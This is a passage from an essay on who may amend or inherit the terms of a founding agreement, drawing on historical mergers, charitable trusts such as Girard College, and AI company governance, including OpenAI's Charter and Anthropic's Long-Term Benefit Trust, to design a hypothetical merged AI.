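| Coburg and Bavaria, 1920 | Coburg's local authorities, through the Constitutional Court | The court, if circumstances have changed fundamentally, or the federal parliament by amending the constitution |
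| East and West Germany, 1990 | Each eastern state, through the courts | The federal parliament, with two-thirds majorities for terms in the constitution |

Scotland's people depended on 45 MPs, whom the other MPs could outvote, and later relied on whatever political pressure they could apply. Coburg's people could rely on their town councils if at least one was willing to sue. Eastern Germany's people have the most protection of the three, because their five state governments can sue and vote in the Bundesrat. None of these arrangements clearly gives the weaker side's representatives the power to agree to new terms on its behalf.

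It is safe to let either town enforce a promise alone, because Coburg loses nothing if Neustadt sues. But if Neustadt alone could also release Bavaria from the promise, Bavaria might buy its consent with a new school and give Coburg nothing. An agreement for a merged AI could therefore let any one heir enforce the original terms but require most or all of them to consent to a change.

Frowein thought that once a party to a merger no longer exists, only people or institutions that still have rights under the treaty can consent to changes. Coburg's treaty, for example, obliged Bavaria to take over Coburg's payments to local churches. Frowein argued that the churches could claim this money in their own name. If so, they could presumably agree to a lump sum instead.

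Amendment is much easier when one of the original parties survives, as the contract for Coburg's theatre shows. In 1919 the state of Coburg made a contract with the town about the former court theatre. After the merger, Bavaria and the town replaced that contract in 1924, then supplemented the new one in 1970 and again later. They needed no legal fiction or court ruling, because the town was an original party and still existed to negotiate. The founders of a merged AI could likewise make their promises directly to parties that will outlast the merger, such as the farmers downstream or an association that represents them.

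It is harder to get the consent of later generations. When the Prince of Hohenzollern-Hechingen gave his principality to Prussia in 1849, the treaty called for the consent of his adult male relatives, and required those born later to give theirs as soon as they came of age. This comes closer to Jefferson's principle than most treaties do, but the requirement covered only the prince's family, not his subjects, and the heirs don't seem to have been free to refuse.

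Frowein mentions a suggestion that, if the treaty of 1707 does bind Parliament, the Scots could vote to release it from a term. The decision would then belong to the living people of the weaker founder, whose wishes may differ a good deal from those of the parliament that signed for them. But somebody has to call the vote, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court held that the modern Scottish Parliament, which Westminster created in 1998, could not hold a referendum on independence without Westminster's agreement.

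## Charitable trusts whose founders are dead

Coburg's towns had to persuade a court that they could speak for a state that no longer existed. A trust set up in a will starts only after its founder's death, so trust lawyers have always had to plan for a missing founder. Over several centuries, judges have worked out which of a dead founder's terms can change and who can change them.

### How a trust works

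A trust separates owning property from benefiting from it. The founder, or settlor, gives property to a trustee and sets the terms on which the trustee must use it for a beneficiary. If a woman leaves her house to her brother in trust for her daughter, the brother becomes the legal owner and can rent it out. But the rent is for the daughter, who can sue him if he keeps it.

A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as educating orphans, rather than particular beneficiaries. The orphans it might help usually can't sue to enforce its terms, so an attorney general or a similar official enforces them for the public. A charitable trust may also last forever, which the law traditionally did not allow for family trusts.

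A trust's terms may give someone the power to amend them. According to XXIV Old Buildings (2017), a set of barristers' chambers in London, the holder must follow the power's wording strictly and may well hold it as a fiduciary, someone who must act for other people's benefit. This would help with one of the awkward outcomes in the river agreement. If the water company took over the charity's vote as a fiduciary, it would have to cast that vote in the salmon's interest, and a court could take the vote away if the company used it for its own benefit.

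A trust continues even if its trustee dies, resigns, goes bankrupt or refuses the job. If its terms don't provide a replacement, a court appoints one, who takes over the property and the duties on the same terms. In 1844 the U.S. Supreme Court explained that even if a city were an unsuitable trustee, a court would appoint a new one and the gift would stand. Under such a rule, the city and the company would not have gained control of the river when the charity went bankrupt. They would still have needed a third signature, and a court would have appointed someone to decide whether to give it.

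### Lives in being plus 21 years

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the seventeenth century to stop landowners from controlling family property indefinitely. Under the traditional rule, a gift in a trust is valid only if any right to it is certain from the start to become definite within 21 years after the death of the last survivor among people alive when the trust began.

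Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate, used almost all the time the perpetuities rule allowed. He died in 1919, and his will held back most of his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last of the grandchildren who were alive when he died. *$100 Million Finally to Be Split Between Descendants* (Kim, 2011) reports that this last grandchild died in 1989, so the wait ended in 2010. The next year, twelve descendants aged 19 to 94 shared at least $100 million (ABA Journal, *Perpetuities Rule Finally Ends $100M Waiting Game for Lumber Baron's Heirs*). Some relatives had received $5 million from leases in Minnesota much earlier, because that state did not permit so long a trust (All About Estates, *The Goose that Laid the Golden Egg*).

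Burt controlled his money for 91 years after his death, nearly five times Jefferson's 19, because the time limit depends on the last death in a group that the founder can choose. Lawyers who wanted the longest possible period used to name the living descendants of a monarch, since some were usually babies and all were easy to trace. A company can't be a member of this group. If a trust has no human lives to measure by, the period is only 21 years, so a merged AI founded by companies would have a limit close to Jefferson's.

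### Ending a trust early

In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will had set aside shares for a young man and directed the trustees to reinvest the income until he was 25. At 21 he asked for everything, and the court granted his request. The property was already meant for him alone, so the founder had only postponed when he could enjoy it.

Courts later extended this to groups. According to the Alberta Law Reform Institute (2023), the beneficiaries of a trust can end or change it "without reference to the wishes of the settlor or the trustees" if they are all adults of sound mind, all agree, and together are entitled to the whole of the property. This applies even if they are entitled one after another, such as a widow who receives the income for life and the children who get the capital when she dies.

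This rule comes close to Jefferson's view that the dead have no rights, and beneficiaries can use it without waiting 19 years. But one beneficiary who refuses can keep the founder's terms in force. The rule also fails if the beneficiaries include people who don't exist yet, such as future grandchildren in many family trusts, because they can't agree.

In England, the UK Parliament's *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets a court approve changes to a trust on behalf of children, people who may qualify as beneficiaries later, and "any person unborn", but only if the change would benefit the person it is consenting for. Adults who can consent for themselves must still do so. In a 2015 judgment published by The National Archives, a judge used the act to approve changes to four family trusts on behalf of the children and anyone not yet born who might become a beneficiary.

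Benefit can mean more than money. In 1968 the Court of Appeal refused to let a father move his sons' trusts to Jersey, where they would have paid much less tax. Lord Denning, the senior judge, thought the boys would do better to grow up in England, though they might have preferred the money. A judge who speaks for people who can't object therefore has to decide what is good for them.

### A founder's purpose after death

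American courts give the founder more protection. In a Massachusetts case of 1889, a father had left his son, Adelbert Claflin, $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. After turning 21, the son asked for all of it at once. Like the young man in the English case, he was the only person with an interest in the money, but the court refused. It held that the father could attach conditions to his gift and that these were lawful.

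Most states have since adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that distinguishes between living and dead founders. While the founder is alive, she and all the beneficiaries can agree to end a trust, even if this defeats one of its material purposes. After her death, the beneficiaries can end it by agreement only if continuing it is no longer necessary for any material purpose. She can no longer change her mind and nobody can change it for her, so her wishes become harder to set aside even though they no longer affect her.

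The founders of a merged AI would have to choose between the English and American approaches. Under the English approach, everyone with an interest could rewrite the goals if they all agreed and a judge consented on behalf of people not yet born. Even unanimous agreement might not be enough to drop the salmon goal under the American approach.

### As near as possible

Charitable trusts need a different remedy because they have no complete set of beneficiaries who could agree to a change. If a charity's purpose fails, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose under the doctrine of *cy-près* (Norman French for "as near as possible"). Francis Jackson of Boston, for example, left money for the campaign against slavery when he died in 1861. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts approved spending the money on educating people who had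 been enslaved.

*Estate of S. Girard, Trust for Girard College* (Simpson, 2016) quotes Pennsylvania's present statute, which applies when a trust's purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable or wasteful". The court must then carry out the founder's charitable intention as nearly as it can, and the property doesn't go back to the founder's heirs. A separate rule lets a court change an administrative provision, such as a restriction on investments, as far as necessary to preserve the trust.

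A judge using the second rule has to separate means from ends. If the river agreement told the AI to open the dam's lowest gate every July for the salmon, and the water there was no longer cold, a judge could treat the gate as a means and choose another. The salmon would be harder to classify. The charity might have cared about that species alone, or chosen salmon as a good sign of a healthy river, and nobody could ask which because the charity had dissolved.

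### Stephen Girard and the growing city

Judges repeatedly had to answer such questions about a school in Philadelphia. One judge, Joseph O'Keefe, suggested the will that founded it might be "the most litigated will in history", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Girard's uncertainties persist amid disputes* (2015).

Stephen Girard, a sea captain from France who became a banker in Philadelphia, was probably the richest man in the United States when he died in December 1831. Chief Justice Castille recounts in *City of Philadelphia v. Cumberland County Board of Assessment Appeals* (2013) that Girard left most of his estate of nearly $7 million to the city in trust, mainly for a boarding school for "poor male white orphans". The school, Girard College, opened in 1848. If the city knowingly broke the conditions, much of the money was to pass to Pennsylvania, and if Pennsylvania also failed,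 to the United States, so each substitute had a reason to watch the trustee before it.

In 1854 Pennsylvania merged Philadelphia with 28 surrounding municipalities. The city's area grew from about two square miles to 129, and the old city got only 20 of the 85 seats in the lower chamber of the new council. Girard's heirs argued that the original city, his trustee, had ceased to exist and that they should get any money the school didn't need. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Girard v. Philadelphia* (1868) because the city was still the same corporation despite its new name and size, and because a court would have appointed another trustee if it hadn't been.

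The heirs had a stronger argument about control of the money. Girard had left any money the school did not need to the old city's police and streets, and voters from the new districts could now decide how to spend it. The court put this question off because there was no surplus. It could preserve the trustee's legal identity without leaving control with the people Girard had trusted.

The state legislature thought the city council had been running the school without clear direction, so in 1869 it transferred control to a new Board of City Trusts. Judges appointed most of the members. The city went to court to stop the transfer and lost, because Pennsylvania had created the city and could reorganise it. The state's judges later reasoned that anyone who chose a city as trustee accepted whatever changes the legislature might make to that city.

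### Two ways to end a conflict with the law

In 1954 the board turned away two boys, William Foust and Robert Felder, aged eight and seven, because they were Black. The city and the state supported the boys, but the board defended the will, and Pennsylvania's courts sided with the board. In April 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed their decision, holding that the board was a state agency and that the Constitution forbade it to discriminate, even as a trustee.

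The trust's terms now conflicted with the law binding its trustee. A court could remove the conflict by dropping the word "white" from the terms or by finding a trustee that the ruling didn't cover. Without being asked, the Orphans' Court, which supervised wills and trusts in Philadelphia, removed the board that September and appointed thirteen private citizens in October. According to Judge McLaughlin, one of the new trustees later testified that their oath included a promise to manage the will as Girard had written it.

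Pennsylvania's supreme court approved the change by four votes to one. Jones (1958), in *Girard College Trusteeship*, agreed with the lower court that a trustee must be "fitted to the trust and not the trust to the trustee". He thought Girard mainly wanted a school for white orphans, and that the city was just a convenient body that could run it forever.

Justice Musmanno dissented, noting that nobody had accused the board of misconduct. He also thought Girard had wanted the city specifically. The will left many details to the city "with more confidence" because Girard expected Philadelphians to take special care in choosing their councillors. If Musmanno was right, the court had broken one of Girard's terms to save another. On his view, it had also used the rule for replacing trustees, which is meant to help a trust survive an accident, to avoid a legally required change to the trust's terms.

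The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and the school stayed all white for ten more years. Temple University's *Timeline* records seven months of picketing in 1965. Martin Luther King Jr. spoke to the demonstrators that August. In December the city, the state and the mothers of seven Black boys sued in federal court.

In March 1968 a federal appeals court ordered the school to admit the seven boys. McLaughlin wrote that the new trustees were even more clearly agents of the state than the old ones, because a state court had chosen them and committed them to keeping the restriction. The Supreme Court let this decision stand on 20 May, and three days later the trustees voted to admit Black pupils. Foust and Felder were by then over 20 and could not attend, because the will set an upper age limit of ten for admission.

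| Period | Who ran the trust | How the arrangement ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1832–1869 | The city, mostly through its council | The state legislature created a separate board |
| 1869–1957 | The Board of City Trusts | A court removed it so that the school could stay white |
| 1957–1968 | Thirteen private citizens | They asked to step down after losing in federal court |
| Since 1968 | The Board of City Trusts | It still runs the school |

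McLaughlin also thought that Girard would have been "quietly happy" to see the school open to everyone. This is a poor reason for the decision, because a judge can easily attribute his own opinions to a dead man. Girard owned about thirty slaves when he died and left them to the city of New Orleans, so we can't be sure what he would have wanted in 1968. A separate opinion in the same case, *Pennsylvania v. Brown*, gave a better reason, which doesn't require guessing what Girard would have thought. When he gave the state a large part in his plan, he took the risk that constitutional law would change after his death.

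### Boarding school or day school

The school admitted girls from 1984, and its pupils no longer have to be orphans. Neither change led to anything like the fight over race. In 2013, the board asked to close the boarding houses and the high school temporarily and run a day school for younger children. The school's main fund had fallen from $333 million in 2007 to less than $198 million in 2011, and the board forecast that the money would run out within 25 years.

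The Orphans' Court refused in 2014, and Simpson upheld the decision. Housing the children and keeping them until they could support themselves was part of what Girard had given them, so the court could not treat it as an administrative detail. It was also still practicable, because the fund had recovered to $262 million and the trust had taken in $3.5 million more than it spent in 2013. Girard's will had also provided for lean years by telling the trustees to take as many orphans as the income would support, and the school had gone from 1,700 pupils in 1948 to 285 in 1985. The board remained free to ask again if its finances got worse.

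A term that adjusts itself to circumstances is less likely to need amending. Girard foresaw that income would vary, and his rule about numbers still worked after 180 years. But he apparently didn't imagine that the law might one day require equal treatment, and his rule about race ended in a constitutional case.

### The Barnes Foundation moves to Philadelphia

Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, kept a major collection of modern paintings in a gallery in Merion, near Philadelphia. His terms required the paintings to stay exactly where he had hung them. They also gave Lincoln University, a historically Black school, the right to nominate four of the foundation's five trustees after he and his wife had died.

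By 2002 the foundation was short of money and asked to move the collection into the city. Wealthy donors offered to help if it moved. In 2004 a judge allowed the foundation to move and to expand its board from five members to fifteen, which left Lincoln's nominees in the minority. The new gallery opened in 2012 with the pictures in their old arrangement.

An earlier ruling about the Barnes, which Simpson quotes, held that a court could not depart from a founder's terms for "mere convenience". The judge in 2004 thought the move was necessary to save the foundation and that the building's location was not essential to its purpose. Critics replied that the donors had partly created this necessity by making their help conditional on the move. A similar danger would arise if a rich founder of a merged AI could leave it short of money and then offer to pay for new goals.

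Lincoln's position also resembles that of a founder's named successor. Lincoln kept its right to nominate trustees, but the court created enough new seats to outvote its nominees. An agreement meant to protect a successor's vote must therefore also fix the total number of votes.

### Turgot, Mill and the case for keeping promises

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked perpetual endowments in an article for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that founders can't foresee what society will need, and that the people who run a foundation gradually lose the founder's enthusiasm but keep spending the money. If everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have had to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. He concluded that governments could change or abolish old foundations.

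In *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), John Stuart Mill argued that a founder's instructions deserved respect for as long as the founder could reasonably foresee their effects, after which the state should be free to use the money for something better. Officials who depended on the old arrangement would keep their incomes for life. In *Endowments* (1869), Mill put more weight on what founders contribute. He argued that majorities pay for what they already value, while a private founder can pay for an experiment that most people think foolish, and some of those experiments succeed. He therefore wanted founders to be free to start unusual projects, but not to keep them going forever.

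Defenders of the founder's terms argue that the founder has a right to have them kept. Jones quotes an 1838 judgment which held that depriving a donor of this right would be "a fraud on his generosity". It is hard to see who is defrauded once the donor is dead, though a living person may well want assurance that others will keep their word. Defenders also argue that people will give less if they expect later generations to change their terms.

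There is little evidence for the second reason. Since 1960, English law has let courts redirect a charity's money once the original purpose is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use it, which is an easier test to meet than Pennsylvania's. People in England still found charities, but we can't tell how many more they would have founded under a stricter law. The argument is probably stronger for a merged AI, because a company can refuse to join, whereas Girard had to leave his money to somebody.

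### Trusts that last a thousand years

Many American states have gone the opposite way from Turgot and Mill by letting families set up trusts that last for centuries or forever. Since 1986 the federal tax on gifts that skip a generation has exempted a certain amount, which a family can put in a perpetual trust to shelter it from that tax in every later generation. States compete for trust business by loosening the rule against perpetuities. South Dakota has no limit, Nevada allows 365 years and Florida allows 1,000. In 2010 England, by contrast, replaced a limit based on lives in being with a fixed 125 years for most new trusts.

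More than half of the states now permit such trusts. Greenleaf Trust (2026), a trust company, describes some states whose constitutions still enforce the common-law rule against perpetuities and others that use a 90-year limit. It also reports a ranking of states for modern trusts, based partly on these rules, with South Dakota, Nevada, Tennessee, Alaska and Delaware in the top group. Arkansas is harder to classify because its constitution calls perpetuities contrary to the genius of a republic (Bundy and Bundy, *Private Wealth 2026*), but its legislature has loosened the rule.

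A trust that lasts this long will have too many beneficiaries for unanimous consent to be realistic. If every descendant has two children and a generation takes 30 years, the twelfth generation, born about 360 years after the founder, will have 2¹² = 4,096 members. If each member independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a change, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or less than 2%.

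Lawyers who draft these trusts, which may last for a thousand years, often provide another way to change them. They may name a "protector", who can replace the trustee or amend some of the terms. Many states also let a trustee with suitable powers move the assets to a new trust with different terms, which is called decanting.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

Founders could attach their votes to offices with duties and name a neutral body to fill any vacancy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds votes of a kind, since its trustees can choose some of the company's directors. If the river charity's vote belonged to an office that had to protect the river's wildlife, the holder could agree to stop the cold water once the salmon had gone and ask in return for something to help the otters.

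The agreement could also appoint a guardian for people not yet born, on the model of the 1958 act. If the city, the company and today's farmers all wanted to use up the groundwater beneath the valley, the guardian could refuse, because the change would not benefit the farmers' grandchildren. But an English judge can only approve or reject changes that somebody brings to court, and a guardian with only that power could not help later generations remove a goal that the living wanted to keep. The guardian would also need the right to propose amendments.

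The guardian would also have to be independent of the people asking for a change. In 2013 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was supposed to protect the public's interest in Girard's charity, generally supported the board's plan to close the boarding houses. The Orphans' Court refused to let the school's former pupils join the case as a party, but it appointed an outside lawyer to examine the evidence. Its decision largely followed the cautious course he suggested.

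All these safeguards depend on a court with authority over the trust. A judge can remove a trustee because banks will then refuse the old trustee's signature and accept the new one's. A merged AI that held the founders' property would be much like a trustee, but a judge's order would achieve little if the AI controlled the dam and the servers it ran on.

Even a court that could replace the AI might use that power to keep an unjust term, as the Orphans' Court did in 1957. Foust and Felder's supporters could turn to federal judges, who could overrule Pennsylvania's courts. If two great powers shared an AI and set up one court to supervise it, people wronged by that court could not appeal to a higher one.

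## AI companies that are restructured or bought

Girard's trust changed trustees three times in 136 years. AI companies are among the most likely founders of a merged AI, and they change much faster. OpenAI reorganised itself twice in its first ten years. In June 2026 it filed papers for a possible stock market listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX less than three years after Elon Musk founded it. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026.

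Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one way their race could end, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks.

### Where a founder's vote goes in a merger

When two companies merge under Delaware law, one usually survives and the other ceases to exist. Section 259 of the state's corporation law, *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), gives the survivor all the rights and powers of both companies and makes it answerable for their debts and duties. If the water company in the river agreement merged into a mining company, the mining company would get the water company's vote. Nobody would have to recognise the mining company as the new holder, which UN members had to do for Russia, or invent a legal fiction, which a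 German court did for Coburg.

Two limits on this rule would matter to a merged AI. First, the Delaware Code doesn't authorise a charity to merge into a business if the charity would lose its charitable status, although a business may merge into a charity. Under that law, the water company couldn't use an ordinary merger to absorb the fishing charity and its veto. Second, when trust companies merge, their posts as trustee or guardian pass to the surviving company, but anyone with an interest can ask a court to appoint somebody else. Founders could adopt a similar rule for votes, so that a buyer would receive the vote but the other voters could challenge its fitness to hold it.

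Founders can also change the default by contract. A clause that binds each party's "successors and assigns" confirms that whoever takes over a founder must keep its promises. A ban on assignment stops a founder from transferring its rights without the others' consent. A change-of-control clause applies when a founder gets a new owner, even if the founder still exists. It may require the other parties' consent to the sale, or end the founder's rights if the sale goes ahead without that consent.

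The difference between the last two clauses decided a dispute about BioVeris, a company that Roche bought. National Law Review's *Anti-Assignment Provisions and Reverse Triangular Mergers* quotes the contract, which forbade any party to assign its rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without the others' written consent. Roche used a reverse triangular merger, in which, as JD Supra explains, the buyer sets up a shell company and merges it into the target. The shell disappears and the target survives under its new owner. In 2013 a Delaware court held that BioVeris had not assigned anything. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent* treats the ruling as a warning to people who draft such bans.

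| How a buyer gets a founder's vote | What happens to the founder | Whether a ban on assignment prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the vote alone | The founder continues without a vote | Yes |
| It merges the founder into itself | The founder disappears and the buyer takes its rights | It depends on the wording and on whether the others suffer harm |
| It merges a shell into the founder | The founder survives as a subsidiary and keeps its vote | No, under the 2013 ruling |
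| It buys the founder's shares | The founder survives and keeps its vote | Not usually |

The second and fourth rows are based on older Delaware cases listed in Midpage's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*. A change-of-control clause can cover every row except the first, so founders who care about who votes need both clauses.

American bankruptcy law often lets a failed company's representatives transfer its contracts to a buyer even if the contracts forbid it, and it generally overrides clauses that end a contract because one party is insolvent. Contracts that depend on who performs them can be exempt, and a vote on an AI's goals might qualify. If it didn't, a bankrupt founder's creditors could sell its vote to the highest bidder.

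### One buyer and five votes

Suppose a merged AI has five founding companies, each with one vote. Alder is worth $500 billion, Birch $200 billion, Cedar $60 billion, Dogwood $30 billion and Elm $10 billion. Their agreement bans assignment but has no change-of-control clause, so an outsider can buy companies and control their votes.

| Votes needed to change the goals | Cheapest way to control changes | Cheapest way to block every change |
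|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, for $100 billion | The same three |
| Four of five | Every company but Alder, for $300 billion | Dogwood and Elm, for $40 billion |
| Five of five | All five, for $800 billion | Elm, for $10 billion |

Requiring more votes to amend the AI's goals makes it more expensive to buy enough votes to change them, but much cheaper to buy enough to block any change. Under the three-vote rule, an outsider can rewrite the goals by buying founders worth an eighth of all the founders' combined value. Alder has one vote, so it needs only Dogwood and Elm, which together cost 8% of what Alder is worth. It might buy them for other reasons and gain control of the AI almost by accident. Companies do buy members of joint ventures. Lockheed Martin, for example, bought Comsat, the American member of the satellite body Intelsat.

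The founders could allow only one vote per owner. After Alder bought Dogwood and Elm, three votes would be left, and the founders would need to have decided in advance what happens to the threshold. If it stayed at three, Birch and Cedar would each have a veto. If it fell to two out of three, Alder would need only one of them. If every other owner has an even chance of backing any change Alder wants, Alder would then get its way 75% of the time, compared with 69% before the purchases, when it needed two of the other four, so it would still gain a little from buying its partners.

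Alternatively, an independent body could take over the votes of any founder that another founder buys, much as a court fills a vacancy among trustees. Alder would still have one vote in five and need two others. This would remove the incentive to buy votes, but the founders would have to agree on the independent body before any of them knew who would buy whom.

Either remedy needs a broad definition of an owner. Alder could control Elm with just over half of its shares, or perhaps with a loan that Elm can't repay. It could also leave Elm independent and pay it to vote as Alder does. If all five companies were American, a law nationalising them would give the US government every vote, even though the founders had been careful to give each company only one.

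### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a charity without shareholders. In it, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the details to separate agreements.

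A merged AI could begin this way, with one company using its staff and computers to support another's system. But the Charter has no clause on who may amend it or who must keep the promise if OpenAI is sold, fails or comes under government ownership.

In 2019 the OpenAI charity moved its main work into a subsidiary, which it continued to manage. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the directors, but it no longer manages the work it once promised to stop.

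The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, required the new company to adopt the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions for approval, which include using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Understanding* with California instead requires the company to publish the Charter, and describes the Charter as the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this as a renewal of the promise in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group added that the promise would legally bind the company only if its certificate of incorporation contained it, and the certificate does not.

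OpenAI has since published a second set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't list the promise to assist another project. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with other AGI efforts. He also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, which would tell people about an amendment but give no one outside the company a vote on it. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear which text prevails. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

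OpenAI's mission statement has been easy to reword. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company changed it six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely".

### If OpenAI is sold

Of the three events, OpenAI's agreement with California covers only a sale. The charity holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the right to appoint directors. While the charity holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to sell "material assets" or change the stated mission. The company also needs the charity's approval for changes that would particularly harm its rights as holder of those shares, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The merger wording matters because a merger can sometimes remove shareholders' rights without the separate vote that a direct amendment would require.

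All these protections end if the charity gives up its special shares, and under the *Memorandum of Understanding* that decision is "in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the charity's directors. The directors must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general has no veto over the sale, but could go to court if the directors were acting against the charity's purpose.

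Most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board, so many of the people who would have to approve a sale would also have proposed it. The two exceptions are Paul Christiano, who joined the charity's board in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the charity's safety committee. The committee can halt the release of a model, and Kolter has testified in court that it formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. This is good evidence that the charity can influence the company's decisions about particular models, but weaker evidence that it would refuse a sale that would bring it many billions of dollars.

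The agreement has no clause on insolvency or nationalisation, and none that binds successors in general. It mentions succession in one place, where it refers to the safety committee "or any successor committee thereto". The agreement is between an office and a named organisation, so California's next attorney general will automatically take over the state's side. It can't end unless both sides consent in writing. But only the charity signed for OpenAI's side. If the charity gave up its special shares and a buyer took over the company, the buyer could argue that it had promised California nothing.

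### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to the one OpenAI later adopted. xAI gave up that status in 2024. It combined with Musk's social network, X, in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. Musk's announcement joined xAI's founding aim of understanding the universe to SpaceX's aim of carrying life beyond Earth. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that by September, people suing AI companies over an alleged pact to slow down were naming the business as "SpaceXAI".

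A new owner can drop a company's stated purpose more easily than its debts. A lender can sue the new owner for its money, but xAI's aim of understanding the universe isn't a duty owed to anyone in particular. Neither are the voluntary safety commitments that xAI and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Their survival after a takeover depends mainly on whether the new owner wants to keep them.

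If xAI had been a founder of a merged AI, SpaceX would now control its vote. Musk was in charge before and after, so a change-of-control clause triggered only by a change in who was ultimately in charge would not cover two other changes. The vote would now be controlled by a company that launches satellites for the American military, and so has a direct interest in any amendment about military uses of the AI. SpaceX was also about to acquire public shareholders, with a Nasdaq listing planned for 12 June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026).

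### Who may change Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) notes that OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, while xAI publishes only the raw instructions its models receive. Employees write these documents with some advice from outsiders. Anthropic can therefore amend Claude's constitution by itself, without a vote by users or governments.

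The text published in January 2026 ranks Anthropic first among those whose instructions Claude should follow, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle the question. Claude should also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If someone steals the model, or an employee tries to retrain it without authority, Claude should stop helping and stay passive.

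These rules distinguish the company from a thief but not from a lawful buyer. A buyer that completed a proper merger would control Anthropic's official processes and could use them to rewrite the constitution. Claude might still refuse a particular request as an illegitimate grab for power, but the new owner could train the next model on a different constitution.

A new owner could also rely on Anthropic's reason for putting itself first. The constitution bases the company's priority on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom. Anthropic also argues that a model that chose its own overseer would be dangerous, because present models may have flawed values without knowing it. Both are reasonable grounds for Claude to accept human oversight today. But the law can transfer Anthropic's responsibility to someone else.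 A bankruptcy court could sell the company, or Congress could nationalise it.

### The trust that chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic's owners from having complete control. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose only important right is to elect directors, and the number it could elect grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026). The company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

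Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so if one dies, the others can fill the seat. But Anthropic helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said this might help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. A board that picks its own replacements can also keep its founders' outlook long after they have gone.

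Shareholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Until November 2025, one of two routes for making such a change required 75% of the relevant votes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure has required substantial agreement from several parties since the listing. If a 75% rule applied to current votes, the founders would need about half of everyone else's votes to abolish the trust, and nobody could abolish it without the founders.

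At many American companies, founders lose their extra votes when they die or sell their shares. If the same happened at Anthropic, its founders would lose the control their 50.1% gives them, and outside shareholders would gain a majority without buying any shares.

Under Delaware law, a sale of Anthropic by merger would normally need approval from the directors and then from the shareholders. The four directors chosen by the trust could refuse to put a merger forward, and the founders could vote it down, so neither group could easily force a sale on the other. The trustees would have much less power over a government that took the company by law, or over creditors if it failed, because their shares let them choose the company's directors, who might no longer be in charge.

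### By what right a company decides

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that Anthropic's openness about Claude's values doesn't give the company the authority to choose them. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco wrote its constitution. He describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the power to set the principles that govern AI.

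Abiri points out that Anthropic tried a more democratic approach in 2023, when it asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. Roughly half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine measures and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning, which suggests that public input would not ruin the product. However, the other half may contain additions rather than disagreements, and a thousand Americans have no better claim than Anthropic to decide for a user in Kenya.

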